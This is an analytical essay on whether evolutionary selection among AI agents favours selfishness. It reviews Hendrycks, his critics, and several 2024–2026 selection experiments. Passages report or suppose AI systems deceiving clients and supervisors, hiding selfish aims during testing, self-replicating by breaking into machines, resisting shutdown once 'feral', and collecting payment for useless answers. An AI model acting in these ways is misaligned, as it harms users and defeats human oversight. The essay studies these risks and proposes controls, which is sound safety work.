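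Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could work out its strategy by reading its code. Language models then acquired abilities their makers had not foreseen, including explaining how to build a bomb. At each stage developers gave up some transparency for performance. This is good evidence about transparency but weaker evidence about selfishness, since a system can be hard to inspect without harming others to spread itself.

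### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions, but no lion has to know this or intend anything by it. Similarly, Hendrycks counts an AI system as having behaved selfishly if it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, even if it has no concept of a human being.

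He also counts nepotism as selfishness. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder to defend the hive is selfish from what he calls an information-centred view, though most people would call it altruistic. The bee shares much of its genetic information with its sisters and the queen, so its death helps that information to spread. For simplicity, he often calls AI agents selfish when they are generous to one another but not to humans.

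His description of selfishness varies between texts. The 2023 paper describes selfish behaviour as increasing an agent's own propagation, "often at the expense of others". His lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), drop the "often". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

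If a behaviour counts as selfish whenever it helps the agent propagate, then the claim that selection favours selfishness is true almost by definition, and an agent that spreads because its translations are excellent is selfish. If the behaviour must also leave others worse off, the claim becomes informative, but it needs evidence that the traits that spread among AI agents are mostly harmful. Hendrycks himself lists real usefulness to the user among the traits likely to spread.

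Defining selfishness by AIs' influence over humans creates a different problem, because the beneficiary becomes AIs as a whole rather than the agent's own lineage. One of Hendrycks's examples is an AI that helps engineers build a more capable successor that is harder to understand. That may well reduce human control, but it may also make the helper obsolete, in which case helping did not propagate the helper. He says elsewhere in the paper that evolution does not work for the good of the species, and for the same reason we shouldn't expect it to make AI lineages sacrifice themselves for AI in general.

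### Why he expects altruism to pass humans by

Evolution has also produced people who help strangers even when it leaves them somewhat worse off, and vampire bats that feed hungry companions. Hendrycks accepts this and asks what sustains such behaviour, and whether AI agents would behave this way towards humans.

One mechanism is reciprocity, in which an individual helps others because they will return the favour or because a good reputation brings help later. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity could protect humans for as long as they have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return, and he expects far more capable agents to gain similarly little from cooperating with us. Those agents might still trade favours with each other. How soon humans would have too little to offer depends on more than intelligence, since people who own data centres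 and power stations have a lot to offer even a much more intelligent agent.

Another mechanism is kin selection. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is how many more offspring the relative has as a result, *c* is how many fewer the helper has, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly how much more likely than average they are to share the gene. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the sibling has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. Among rival lineages of software, an agent's relatedness to its exact copies would be close to one, so almost any help that gains the copy more than the helper loses could spread. Its relatedness to a human would be around zero. (Hendrycks's paper reverses the inequality, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) Hendrycks adds that humans are much more closely related to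 cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

Groups whose members make sacrifices for one another may also outcompete other groups. Hendrycks replies that this tends to produce kindness within groups and viciousness between them, as in chimpanzees. A group of AIs would gain by including humans only if the humans contributed something.

He also considers whether very intelligent agents might work out that they should treat us well. For that to happen, there must be moral truths that reason can discover, those truths must be good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs must act on them. He doubts that anyone should rely on all three conditions for humanity's future. For instance, an AI that became a sincere utilitarian might conclude that digital minds could produce more happiness than humans do with the same energy.

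Hendrycks has more hope for training incentives, for something like a conscience inside the agent, and for coalitions of AIs that restrain any agent that tries to dominate. So he is predicting what will happen by default, which he thinks people can change.

All these replies are about altruism that selection would have to create. Developers could also give their agents concern for humans at the start and then keep choosing the agents that retain it. The main philosophical reply to Hendrycks is based on this possibility.

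### AI agents as domesticated animals

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies inherit their parents' temperaments, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many gentle and obedient breeds, partly by killing aggressive animals or stopping them from reproducing.

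Critics accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that selection will act on AI, but relies on a narrower one, selection that nobody directs, to infer that the results will be selfish. Lions and liver flukes are products of undirected selection, and we can't assume that directed selection will produce similar results.

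Hendrycks had anticipated part of this in his appendix. He sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection in AI, because the people doing the selecting are under competitive pressure themselves. If a firm picks its most competitive agent because it would otherwise lose its customers, competition has in effect determined the choice. He adds that people may notice a harmful trait only after they depend on the agents that have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that the distinction may not matter for whether selection is happening, but it is crucial for which traits selection will favour.

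They support this with a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them slightly, and nobody plans the result. AI development departs from this in several ways. Companies borrow one another's techniques, so a new system may draw on many earlier ones. They also redesign systems in large steps, sometimes from scratch. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what they want and choose accordingly.

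Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) calls for an actual model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, which this debate still largely lacks. Even a very simple one with invented numbers shows that the outcome depends on how large the selfish agents' advantage is and how often they are caught. Suppose selfish agents leave 10% more copies than the others, and inspectors find and delete a fixed fraction of the selfish ones in each generation. If inspectors delete 5%, the ratio of selfish agents to others still grows by a factor of 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, per generation. Starting from one agent in a hundred, selfish agents make up half the population after about 105 generations. If inspectors delete 15%, the factor is 0.935 and the selfish agents die out. The break-even deletion rate is about 9%. Hendrycks in effect expects a large advantage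 and weak inspection, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect regulators, customers and engineers to make selfishness a disadvantage. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they can't determine which expectation is right.

Boudry and Friederich cite two industries in which competition did not erode safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, under strict regulation. These cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but the airline case applies only partly to AI. A crash kills the customers, so they care about avoiding it. But customers might welcome or fail to notice many of the traits that worry Hendrycks, such as an assistant being so charming that its users can't bear to switch it off, or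 saving its owner money at a stranger's expense. Only regulation would do much to remove such traits, and Boudry and Friederich admit that regulators may find AI harder to control than reactors because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

They deny, however, that people must understand how a system works internally to select for the traits they want. Breeders shaped plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about DNA. Sometimes the results were harmful, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but the harm didn't come from selfishness. They also don't claim that domestication guarantees safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

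### An agent that knows it is being bred

Unlike a dog, a sufficiently capable agent might know what its breeder is looking for. If it already had selfish aims, it could hide them during testing and show them later. Boudry and Friederich accept that such an agent would try to subvert its own domestication, but they object that the scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. To count as Darwinian, they say, selfishness would have to build up gradually over many generations without the designers ever reacting effectively, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

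The charge of circularity is right about the origin of selfishness, since an agent has to want something before it can scheme to get it. It has less force against the claim that inspection could spread hidden selfishness. In the earlier example, where inspectors delete 15% of selfish agents, suppose that one agent in ten thousand is selfish in a way they always miss. The selfish agents they can detect die out as before, but the hidden ones keep their full 10% advantage and make up half the population after about 97 generations. No agent has to become more selfish than its parent for this to happen. The example assumes that the inspectors learn nothing in that time, and Boudry and Friederich could reasonably object to that.

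They also concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, the systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. Competition among such agents for computing time and money would be dangerous for all the reasons Hendrycks gives. After many generations, the agents would probably seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. They conclude that humans must stay in control of decisions to copy AI systems.

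Boudry and Friederich suggest that even then the process might not be blind, because intelligent agents could plan their own evolution. This is reassuring only if there is one planner or the planners cooperate. Suppose a thousand lineages each plan carefully, and some plan to grow as fast as possible while others plan to leave room for everyone else. Every change within a lineage is deliberate, but the fast-growing lineages still become more common, which no one planned. Boudry and Friederich recognise that market competition can produce outcomes no firm intended, and the same is true of competition among lineages of intelligent agents.

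### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction in the "breeder" scenario, while in the "ecosystem" scenario selection arises by itself in an open environment that nobody controls. He equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral. Some current methods of AI development already fit the breeder scenario, such as those that repeatedly vary a system's prompts and keep the versions that score best on a benchmark.

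The two sides largely agree on the categories and on the danger of an uncontrolled ecosystem, but they disagree about how safe breeding is and how close such an ecosystem is.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work, says in its summary of the paper that developers will probably select AI for growing cognitive capacity, which may reduce their control over it. This weakens the comparison with dog breeding. A breeder who wants a better sheepdog doesn't need one that can understand the breeding programme, but a company that wants a better AI agent selects for much the same abilities that would let it recognise when it is being tested.

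Boudry answered the paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He compares self-copying AI to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, and takes the Darwinian danger seriously but thinks it is further off than the three authors suggest. He then sent *PNAS* a letter condensing arguments he had already published online, as he explains in *What Does AI Want?*. In the letter, he grants that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but calls the authors' assessment of how close it is "overstated".

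In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) first argue that breeding can fail because engineers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Such tests easily miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of ten thousand tasks will miss it 99% of the time. The point is sound, but it shows only that breeders may overlook dangerous traits, which need not be selfish.

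Müller and colleagues' point about deception is more damaging to Boudry's position. Boudry had proposed that deceptive behaviour can emerge from training without any evolution, and he and Friederich set such cases aside in their article as not Darwinian. Müller and colleagues reply that evolution could follow deception. An agent that deceives its supervisors might gain the ability to copy itself with inherited variation, and selection would then act on its copies in an environment that nobody controls.

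Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or copied themselves by breaking into other machines as evidence that the threat is near. The break-ins come from the Palisade Research work described earlier, where the models were following instructions to replicate. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this replication did not result from evolution. An ecosystem would also need copies that pay for their own computing, avoid deletion and pass on differences over many generations, and the experiments they cite don't show that.

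They ultimately rely on precaution. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They move from this to a much stronger principle, that the only acceptable course is to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Accepting the declaration doesn't require accepting this stronger principle. But regulators can act on the weaker one without first determining how far off the danger is.

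Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose practical checks that don't require anyone to decide whether an agent is selfish. To tell when a breeder setting has begun to turn into an ecosystem, regulators should check whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on its prompts, memories or tools, and modify what it passes on. They should also check what selection pressures it is under and what it can reach, such as cloud accounts or robots. Developers would record their agents' descent and would not allow an agent to acquire cloud computing on its own.

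### Is selfishness the danger?

Ramsey and Tao, in a paper in *Philosophy of Science* (2026), deny that selfishness is what makes evolving AI dangerous. An army could breed a weapon that kills thousands of people on command but makes no effort to preserve or copy itself. A selfish agent might also fill every idle machine its owner has offered it, crowding out programs the owner no longer needs, without harming anybody.

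Evolution could also make agents dangerous without favouring any harmful trait. If an agent's habit of checking medical doses had no effect on how many copies it left, the habit might decay over the generations, as neutral facts did in Hintze's experiments, and patients would then be at risk.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that today's AI systems cannot be selfish in any deeper sense because they want nothing for themselves. He defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to the fact that a living thing must keep producing and repairing its own parts or die. Things are good or bad for an organism depending on whether they help or threaten this process. Natural selection has given organisms internal mechanisms that select on its behalf, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls vicarious selectors. For example, an animal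 spits out a berry because it tastes bitter, and so avoids being poisoned. Language models, he argues, do not have to maintain themselves in this way. They produce outputs for other people and take their goals from users' prompts, so they have no drive of their own towards survival or dominance.

This may well be right about a chatbot that answers a question and stops, but it is less reassuring about agents that write instructions for their own copies. If an agent's prompt contains the goal of staying in operation, and the agent passes the prompt on, then the goal is heritable even though it began as text somebody wrote. Selection can act on it as on any other inherited difference. Heylighen's account suggests that such agents might develop values if they had to earn their own computing time, because they would then begin to resemble the organisms in which he thinks values arose.

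His account explains how creatures come to value things but doesn't justify those values. The taste for sugar, which Hendrycks mentions as one of evolution's unfortunate legacies, is also a vicarious selector. It once led people to nourishing food but now makes many people ill.

### From selfish behaviour to selfish motives

Hendrycks warns readers not to infer selfish intentions from selfish behaviour, but he doesn't always heed this warning himself. In his introduction, he goes from claiming that influential agents will be selfish to claiming that "they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". The second claim is about motives, so it doesn't follow from his behavioural definition of selfishness.

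In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson examine how selected behaviour relates to motive. They consider parental care, which Hendrycks would count as nepotistic and therefore selfish. Two parents might both look after their children, one because it ultimately wants the child to be well, and the other because it ultimately wants only its own comfort and helps to relieve the discomfort it feels at the child's distress. Selection can favour one parent over the other only if they sometimes behave differently, so Sober and Wilson ask whether they would.

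After noticing that the child needs help, the comfort-seeking parent also has to feel bad about it and judge that helping is the best way to feel better. If the parent is too tired to feel much, or finds that shutting the door works just as well, the child goes without help. Suppose each of these two extra steps happens 95% of the time, independently of the other. Then the parent fails to meet about one in ten of the needs it notices, for reasons that wouldn't affect a parent who simply wants the child to be well. A parent with both motives may be more reliable still, since each motive can make up for a failure of the other.

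Sober and Wilson add that evolution could easily have produced the direct motive. A parent that is distressed by the thought that its child is in need can already think about the child's needs, so wanting them met requires no new concept. The desire also doesn't seem to use more energy. They conclude that psychological egoism is probably false of humans, who have some ultimate concern for others as well as for themselves.

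The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that evolution might have made the longer chain just as dependable, for example by fixing the belief that helping brings relief so firmly that no experience would dislodge it. That is possible, so the argument doesn't prove that parents have altruistic motives. But behaviour that Hendrycks would classify as selfish can still come from an agent that cares about another for the other's sake.

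Part of the reasoning transfers to AI agents, because it needs only an agent that acts on goals and an imperfect link between what it wants and what selection rewards. One agent might keep hospital records in order because it wants them to be accurate, and another because it wants high ratings from the staff. The second agent may eventually find an easier way to get high ratings than keeping the records in order. If the hospital checks the records and copies whichever agent does better, the agent that cares about accuracy will spread. But if the hospital looks only at the ratings, wanting accurate records is no longer an advantage, and the agent that wants ratings may do better.

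The same reasoning can also point to selfish motives, because it implies that selection favours whichever motive most dependably leads to the behaviour it rewards, whether or not that motive is kind. Among agents that copy themselves without supervision, that behaviour is making copies that survive. An agent that wants copies for their own sake should pursue them more dependably than one that makes copies only because they help with some other task. Animals mostly couldn't evolve this desire because they had no concept of leaving descendants, so hunger, lust and affection for the young had to lead them to reproduce instead. A language model already has the concept of a copy, so the inference from selfish behaviour to selfish motives may be stronger for feral AI agents than for animals.

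When humans control the agents, one that openly wanted copies of itself would alarm its operators and probably get fewer of them. Today's agents also get most of their dispositions from human text and their developers' training, and selection can only work on the dispositions these provide. An agent's behaviour when no one is checking, and when helping no longer keeps it running, would be better evidence of its motives than the number of its copies.

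### If every premise were true

Even if Hendrycks is right that selection acts strongly on AI agents, that it favours those that spread at our expense, and that most of them will come to want to spread this way, it would not follow that they ought to want it.

Hendrycks doesn't claim otherwise. He criticises people in the technology world who regard the replacement of humans by AIs as natural or desirable, and says they confuse evolution with progress and goodness. He observes that evolution gave humans xenophobic tendencies and drives arms races that cause suffering and waste resources. He thinks such arms races would be bad for AIs too. He recommends supporting safety research, withholding rights from AIs for several decades, and reducing competition through international cooperation. Each recommendation needs a premise about what matters, for instance that it would be bad for humans to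 lose control of their future. He is entitled to assume that premise, and most readers will accept it, but he doesn't derive it from the facts about selection.

An ethical egoist could derive a duty to be selfish from Hendrycks's argument only by confusing an agent's own good with its fitness. The traits that he expects to spread are not the ones that egoism recommends. A bee that dies for its hive is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but an ethical egoist with no interest in descendants would refuse to do the same.

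An agent that cares about others can still draw some practical advice from the argument. If it helps everyone unconditionally, exploiters may take what it offers and multiply until few helpers remain. If it becomes selfish to avoid being outcompeted, there will be one fewer helper. It would do better to help those who help others in turn, and to support coalitions and rules that take away the exploiters' advantage, which is what Hendrycks proposes for both AIs and humans.

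## Selection experiments on language-model agents

Hendrycks and his critics had almost no experiments on AI agents to base their arguments on. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment simple enough to show which traits selection changed and why.

### A market for arithmetic

Each run began with twenty agents built on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their standing instructions, the system prompt. In each of 25 rounds, all of them worked on the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of an invented currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer and nothing for the text it wrote. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it produced.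 (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which companies bill for a model's output.)

When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it. They then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent. The agents weren't told the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory of earlier rounds and got no feedback. Claude had no information about the market when it rewrote the prompts. So no agent could scheme or even try to do better. The population could change only through which prompts got copied and how the copies varied.

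The experimenters ran each market ten times. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market where errors cost money and fell from 37% to 10% in the market where only tokens did. Average output rose from 312 tokens to 443 in the first market and fell from 309 to 160 in the second.

At the start, agents lost units at about the same rate in both markets. After earning 100 units for answering, an agent that got 37% of its answers right still lost an average of 215 units a round in the first market, and one that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 in the second. Agents needed 80% accuracy to break even in the first market, and the average agent exceeded that by the end. In the second market, they had to write 100 tokens or fewer to break even. The average agent there was still losing 60 units a round at the end, and bankruptcies continued. This difference probably explains why selection narrowed the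 second population much more. All the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the second market's ten runs, whereas an average of about five founding lineages survived per run in the first market.

### What happens without selection

Rewriting can change a population of prompts even when all the prompts do equally well. If every cook who copies out a recipe adds a tip, the recipes get longer although nobody prefers long ones. Similarly, if Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, agents might become more careful even if the market doesn't favor careful ones.

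Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral condition, with no payments and no bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen members of the population. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, and output from 310 tokens to 383. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so both may be due to chance. But there were only ten runs, and the researchers don't rule out a bias in the rewriting.

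From start to end, accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines and fell by 27 in the market that charged for tokens. Compared with the neutral populations at the end, it was 27 points higher in the first market and 57 points lower in the second. If the upward trend in the neutral condition is real, the fines raised accuracy by less than the change from the start suggests, and the token price lowered it by more. The subtraction is rough, because the neutral populations went through more rewriting than those in the market with fines. Both differences in accuracy are significant, and so is the lower token use in the market that charged for tokens. The higher token use in the market with fines is not significant, so selection may not have caused it.

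In the neutral condition, chance alone reduced the twenty founding lineages to about seven after 25 rounds. Any value held only by the lineages that died out would have been lost too.

### How accuracy was lost

The token market did not penalise wrong answers. Accuracy fell because it was a correlated trait, one that changes with another (here, token use) because the two share a basis. Claude is much better at multiplying five-digit numbers when it writes out the steps, and the experimenters had switched off its separate reasoning mode, so all its working appeared in the output it paid for. Across the experiment's 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The correlation was about as strong within each market and in the neutral condition, which indicates that it comes from the model and not from selection.

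Biologists have a standard formula for this, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold used in a 1983 paper on measuring selection. For two traits, accuracy (A) and token use (T), the change in their averages over one generation is:

ΔA = V_A × β_A + C × β_T

ΔT = C × β_A + V_T × β_T

V_A and V_T measure how much heritable variation there is in each trait, and C measures how far the two vary together. β_A and β_T measure how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, with the other held fixed. In the token market, β_A is zero because accuracy by itself makes no difference to survival, while β_T is negative. C is positive, so C × β_T is negative and accuracy falls. If Claude could multiply large numbers without writing anything down, C would be close to zero and the same token price would have left accuracy alone. (The formula leaves out any bias in copying, which is what the neutral condition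 was for.)

The evolved prompts show the mechanism. Late prompts in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations", while late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". An agent that obeys "Silence is mandatory" saves money by skipping the work it needs to get the answer right.

The general-knowledge facts in Hintze's experiments drifted, which is different from changing because a correlated trait was under selection. Drift has no preferred direction, so we would expect some populations to become more accurate and others less. In the token market, accuracy didn't rise in any of the ten runs. A closer parallel to the token market is a lineage that Hintze selected for copying that was reliable and used little computation. The lineage cut the computation needed for each copy more than 20,000-fold, and along the way it lost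 its attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate different pieces of a text to one another. The models could copy their own fixed text without it.

The loss of accuracy is a problem for the idea that people can domesticate AI agents by rewarding what they want. Customers may want correct answers but reward only low prices, because price is easier to see than correctness. Pilgrim and colleagues remark that the result resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks predicted, since the agents kept collecting payment for useless answers, although none was pursuing its own interest.

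The remedy is to penalize errors as well as token use, and the researchers suggest an experiment that does so. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the fine needed. Suppose the only choice is between careful agents, which write 443 tokens per question and are right 94% of the time, and silent agents, which write 160 and are right 10% of the time. Careful agents write 283 more tokens per question but make 0.84 fewer errors, so at one unit per token they come out ahead if the average fine per error is more than about 337 units. With the experiment's fine of 500, customers would have to check about two in three answers. If they checked only half, the silent agents would still win.

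### Cooperation over generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) describe an older experiment that applied selection to how agents treat one another. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own resources. No pair met twice, so an agent could gain from giving only through its reputation. Donors saw a short record of how the recipient and its earlier partners had behaved. After each generation, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

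The results differed among the models, all now long superseded. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, although two of their five runs failed. Those two began with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the three successful runs began at 50% or more. With GPT-4o, resources declined over the generations in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. When agents could also spend resources to reduce another agent's, the Claude populations did better, but the Gemini agents punished one another so often that they ended up with far fewer resources.

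Selection acted on this population, since some strategies survived and others didn't, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the changes newcomers made to the strategies they learned from. The agents knew that the best-performing half would survive, so newcomers could try to improve on the advice they read. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. Donations could therefore have risen with Claude and fallen with GPT-4o even if survivors had been chosen by lot, and there was no neutral control to test this. There is some evidence that selection contributed too, because it favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run.

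The environment was the same for every model, so an environment alone doesn't determine which traits spread. The variants a population starts with and the kinds of new ones it tends to produce also matter.

### When a single agent adapts

Some experiments that researchers describe in evolutionary terms involve no selection among agents. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts from a simulated client that couldn't check their claims. After one session, each agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5, with no instruction for or against lying, went from winning 6% of the contracts to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%.

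In this experiment a single agent adapted once, nothing died out, and no agent left more copies than another. Ying and colleagues nevertheless call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot invade once nearly everyone in a population follows it. Testing that would take a population of deceivers and a few honest newcomers. It's also unclear how much the lies contributed to winning. Before they rewrote anything, the agents told at least one falsehood in more than 80% of sessions but rarely won. Agents that reflected under instructions to be honest also won often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every time. Those wins don't clearly show that honesty works, though, because Gemini deceived in fewer of its turns but made more false claims per session than it did without such instructions.

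In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts, showed pairs of them to simulated audiences, and trained each model further on the versions that most of the audience preferred. After this training, one model's social-media posts beat those of its original version about 57% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was the other model's social-media posts, in which disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% although audiences liked them slightly better than before.

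The audience selected among texts, and the training altered one model at a time. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) usefully distinguishes training within one model, which is like the development of an organism, from selection among lineages of models. El and Zou's result would contribute to selection in this sense if firms dropped the models that sold less and built new ones from those that sold more. Making false claims would then be another correlated trait, since no audience asked for them.

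Agents can also behave differently in different surroundings without any change to the underlying model. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents running on the same model made attacks in 9–14% of their actions when they had to compete to survive, and none when all of them survived and competed only for mates. The paper attributes the difference to what the model had already learned from human text. An observer who saw only the two rates might wrongly conclude that selection had bred a peaceful population.

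### Newer populations of replicators

In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents reproduce and die in a simulated world where they have limited lifespans and must gather energy. They also leave texts that later agents can read and revise. Cooperative norms and attempts at government appeared, and the paper traces the differences between runs to particular inventions and forms of organisation. An agent's ideas could spread widely through these texts even if it left no descendants, so counting offspring would not be enough to tell which values were spreading.

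*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 human users who choose their agents by imitating more successful users, copying both the language model and the attitude users tell it to take. Selection therefore acts on a population, though the agents don't copy themselves. With moderate selection and occasional random changes, no single combination of model and attitude takes over, and the population fluctuates around a mixture. In such a case, even a fully described environment may not favour one value over all others.

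Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, studied self-copying programs, which are short pieces of machine code and not language models. A population of 16,384 programs starts as random bytes. Pairs of programs share a memory, and a program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. Every operation uses energy. A program can steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of what the partner loses is wasted. Self-copying programs appeared, and stealing remained rare even when partners met at random.

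To find out why, the researchers built a simpler model with two fixed types. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each when they meet, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. A defector that meets a cooperator gains 3.5, while the cooperator loses 2. Agents with more energy are more likely to copy themselves over their partners. With these payoffs, the order of events determines which type takes over. If each pair interacts first and then competes to copy, a defector can use the energy it has just gained to replace the cooperator, and defectors take over. If copying comes first, both members of a pair are the same type by the time they interact, so cooperators gain energy and take over.

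In this work, a "cooperator" is just a program that didn't steal. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that these programs still reproduced by erasing their partners, so someone told only that selection favoured cooperation might imagine much kinder behaviour.

### Selection for what, and where

In the arithmetic experiment, populations that started out alike went through the same process, but accuracy became nearly universal under one payment rule and rare under another. As with Lewontin's RNA molecules, the claim that "selection favours accurate agents" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the environment, which here is the rule for who pays for what.

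Two small markets can't refute the claim that certain traits spread in almost every environment. Supporting that claim would take evidence from many environments, and the traits would have to be distinct from success itself. The surviving agents in both markets were good at avoiding bankruptcy, but this is weak evidence for the claim because avoiding bankruptcy was most of what fitness meant in this experiment.

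If a value's spread were enough to show that agents ought to hold it, agents ought to be careful in one market and careless in the other, even though the customers asked the same questions. A defender of this argument could say that each agent ought to have whatever trait spreads in its own environment. But then an agent should give correct answers only where errors are expensive, as a dishonest tradesman might.

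Huxley had made a similar point about plants in a cooling climate, but people choose payment rules, unlike the climate. A company deciding whether to fine its agents for errors can learn from this experiment what each rule is likely to produce. The experiment can't show whether wrong answers matter, and the company has to decide that before it can say which of the two populations turned out well.

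### Behaviour and values

The experiment doesn't show that the token market bred agents that didn't care about the truth. An agent that wanted to be right but obeyed an instruction to stay silent would have given the same short, wrong answers as an indifferent one, and been charged the same amount. All the agents also had identical weights, so selection had no differences to act on in their concern for accuracy or their willingness to follow a system prompt. Whatever Claude had acquired of either in training was the same in the last round as in the first.

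We could instead count the prompt as part of the agent. One evolved prompt in the market with fines included "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed", which reads like a statement of values, and in that sense selection spread it. But a sentence in a prompt may guide an agent's behaviour only in arithmetic. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) notes that even in people, the link between values and behaviour is strong for some values and marginal for others. To find out whether the agents valued accuracy, someone would have to give them other kinds of work and see whether they stayed accurate when it put them at a disadvantage and their prompts didn't mention it.

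The cooperation experiment is clearer on this point, because Vallinder and Hughes told every agent that its goal was to end up with as many units as possible. An agent that learned to give away more of its resources had found a better way to pursue that goal, and may not have cared about the recipient. Likewise, the bidders that Ying and colleagues studied had no goal except to win the contract. Their recorded reflections often show a deliberate choice to deceive, which is better evidence about motives than behaviour alone. But in both experiments the researchers fixed the agents' ultimate aim in advance, and only the way the agents pursued it changed.

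## Models in which selection favours concern for others

Mathematical models of evolution, unlike the experiments on donating and bidding, can let the agents' ultimate aims vary. In several of these models, selection favours agents that help others even when doing so leaves them worse off. This conflicts less than it seems to with Hendrycks's claim that selection usually favours selfishness, because of whom the agents help.

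### Hamilton's rule and who meets whom

Hamilton's rule, which Hendrycks applies to relatives, is that helping spreads when *rb* > *c*. The rule depends on assortment, the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, and not on family ties as such.

Suppose that an agent loses 1 unit each time it helps, its partner gains 3, and helpers make up a fifth of the population. If agents meet at random, everyone meets a helper in a fifth of encounters and so gains an average of 0.6 units per encounter. Helpers also lose 1 unit per encounter, which leaves them 1 unit behind non-helpers. If instead half of each agent's encounters are with its own type and the other half are random, a helper meets another helper 60% of the time, and a non-helper meets one only 10% of the time. Helpers then gain 1.8 units and lose 1, for a net gain of 0.8, while non-helpers gain 0.3.

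The difference between those two chances, 60% and 10%, is *r*. Helpers receive *rb* more than non-helpers and lose *c*, so they do better when *rb* > *c*, as they do here, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. Family life can produce such a difference. For full siblings *r* is one half, and for half-siblings it is a quarter, so with these values of *b* and *c* selection would favour helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling.

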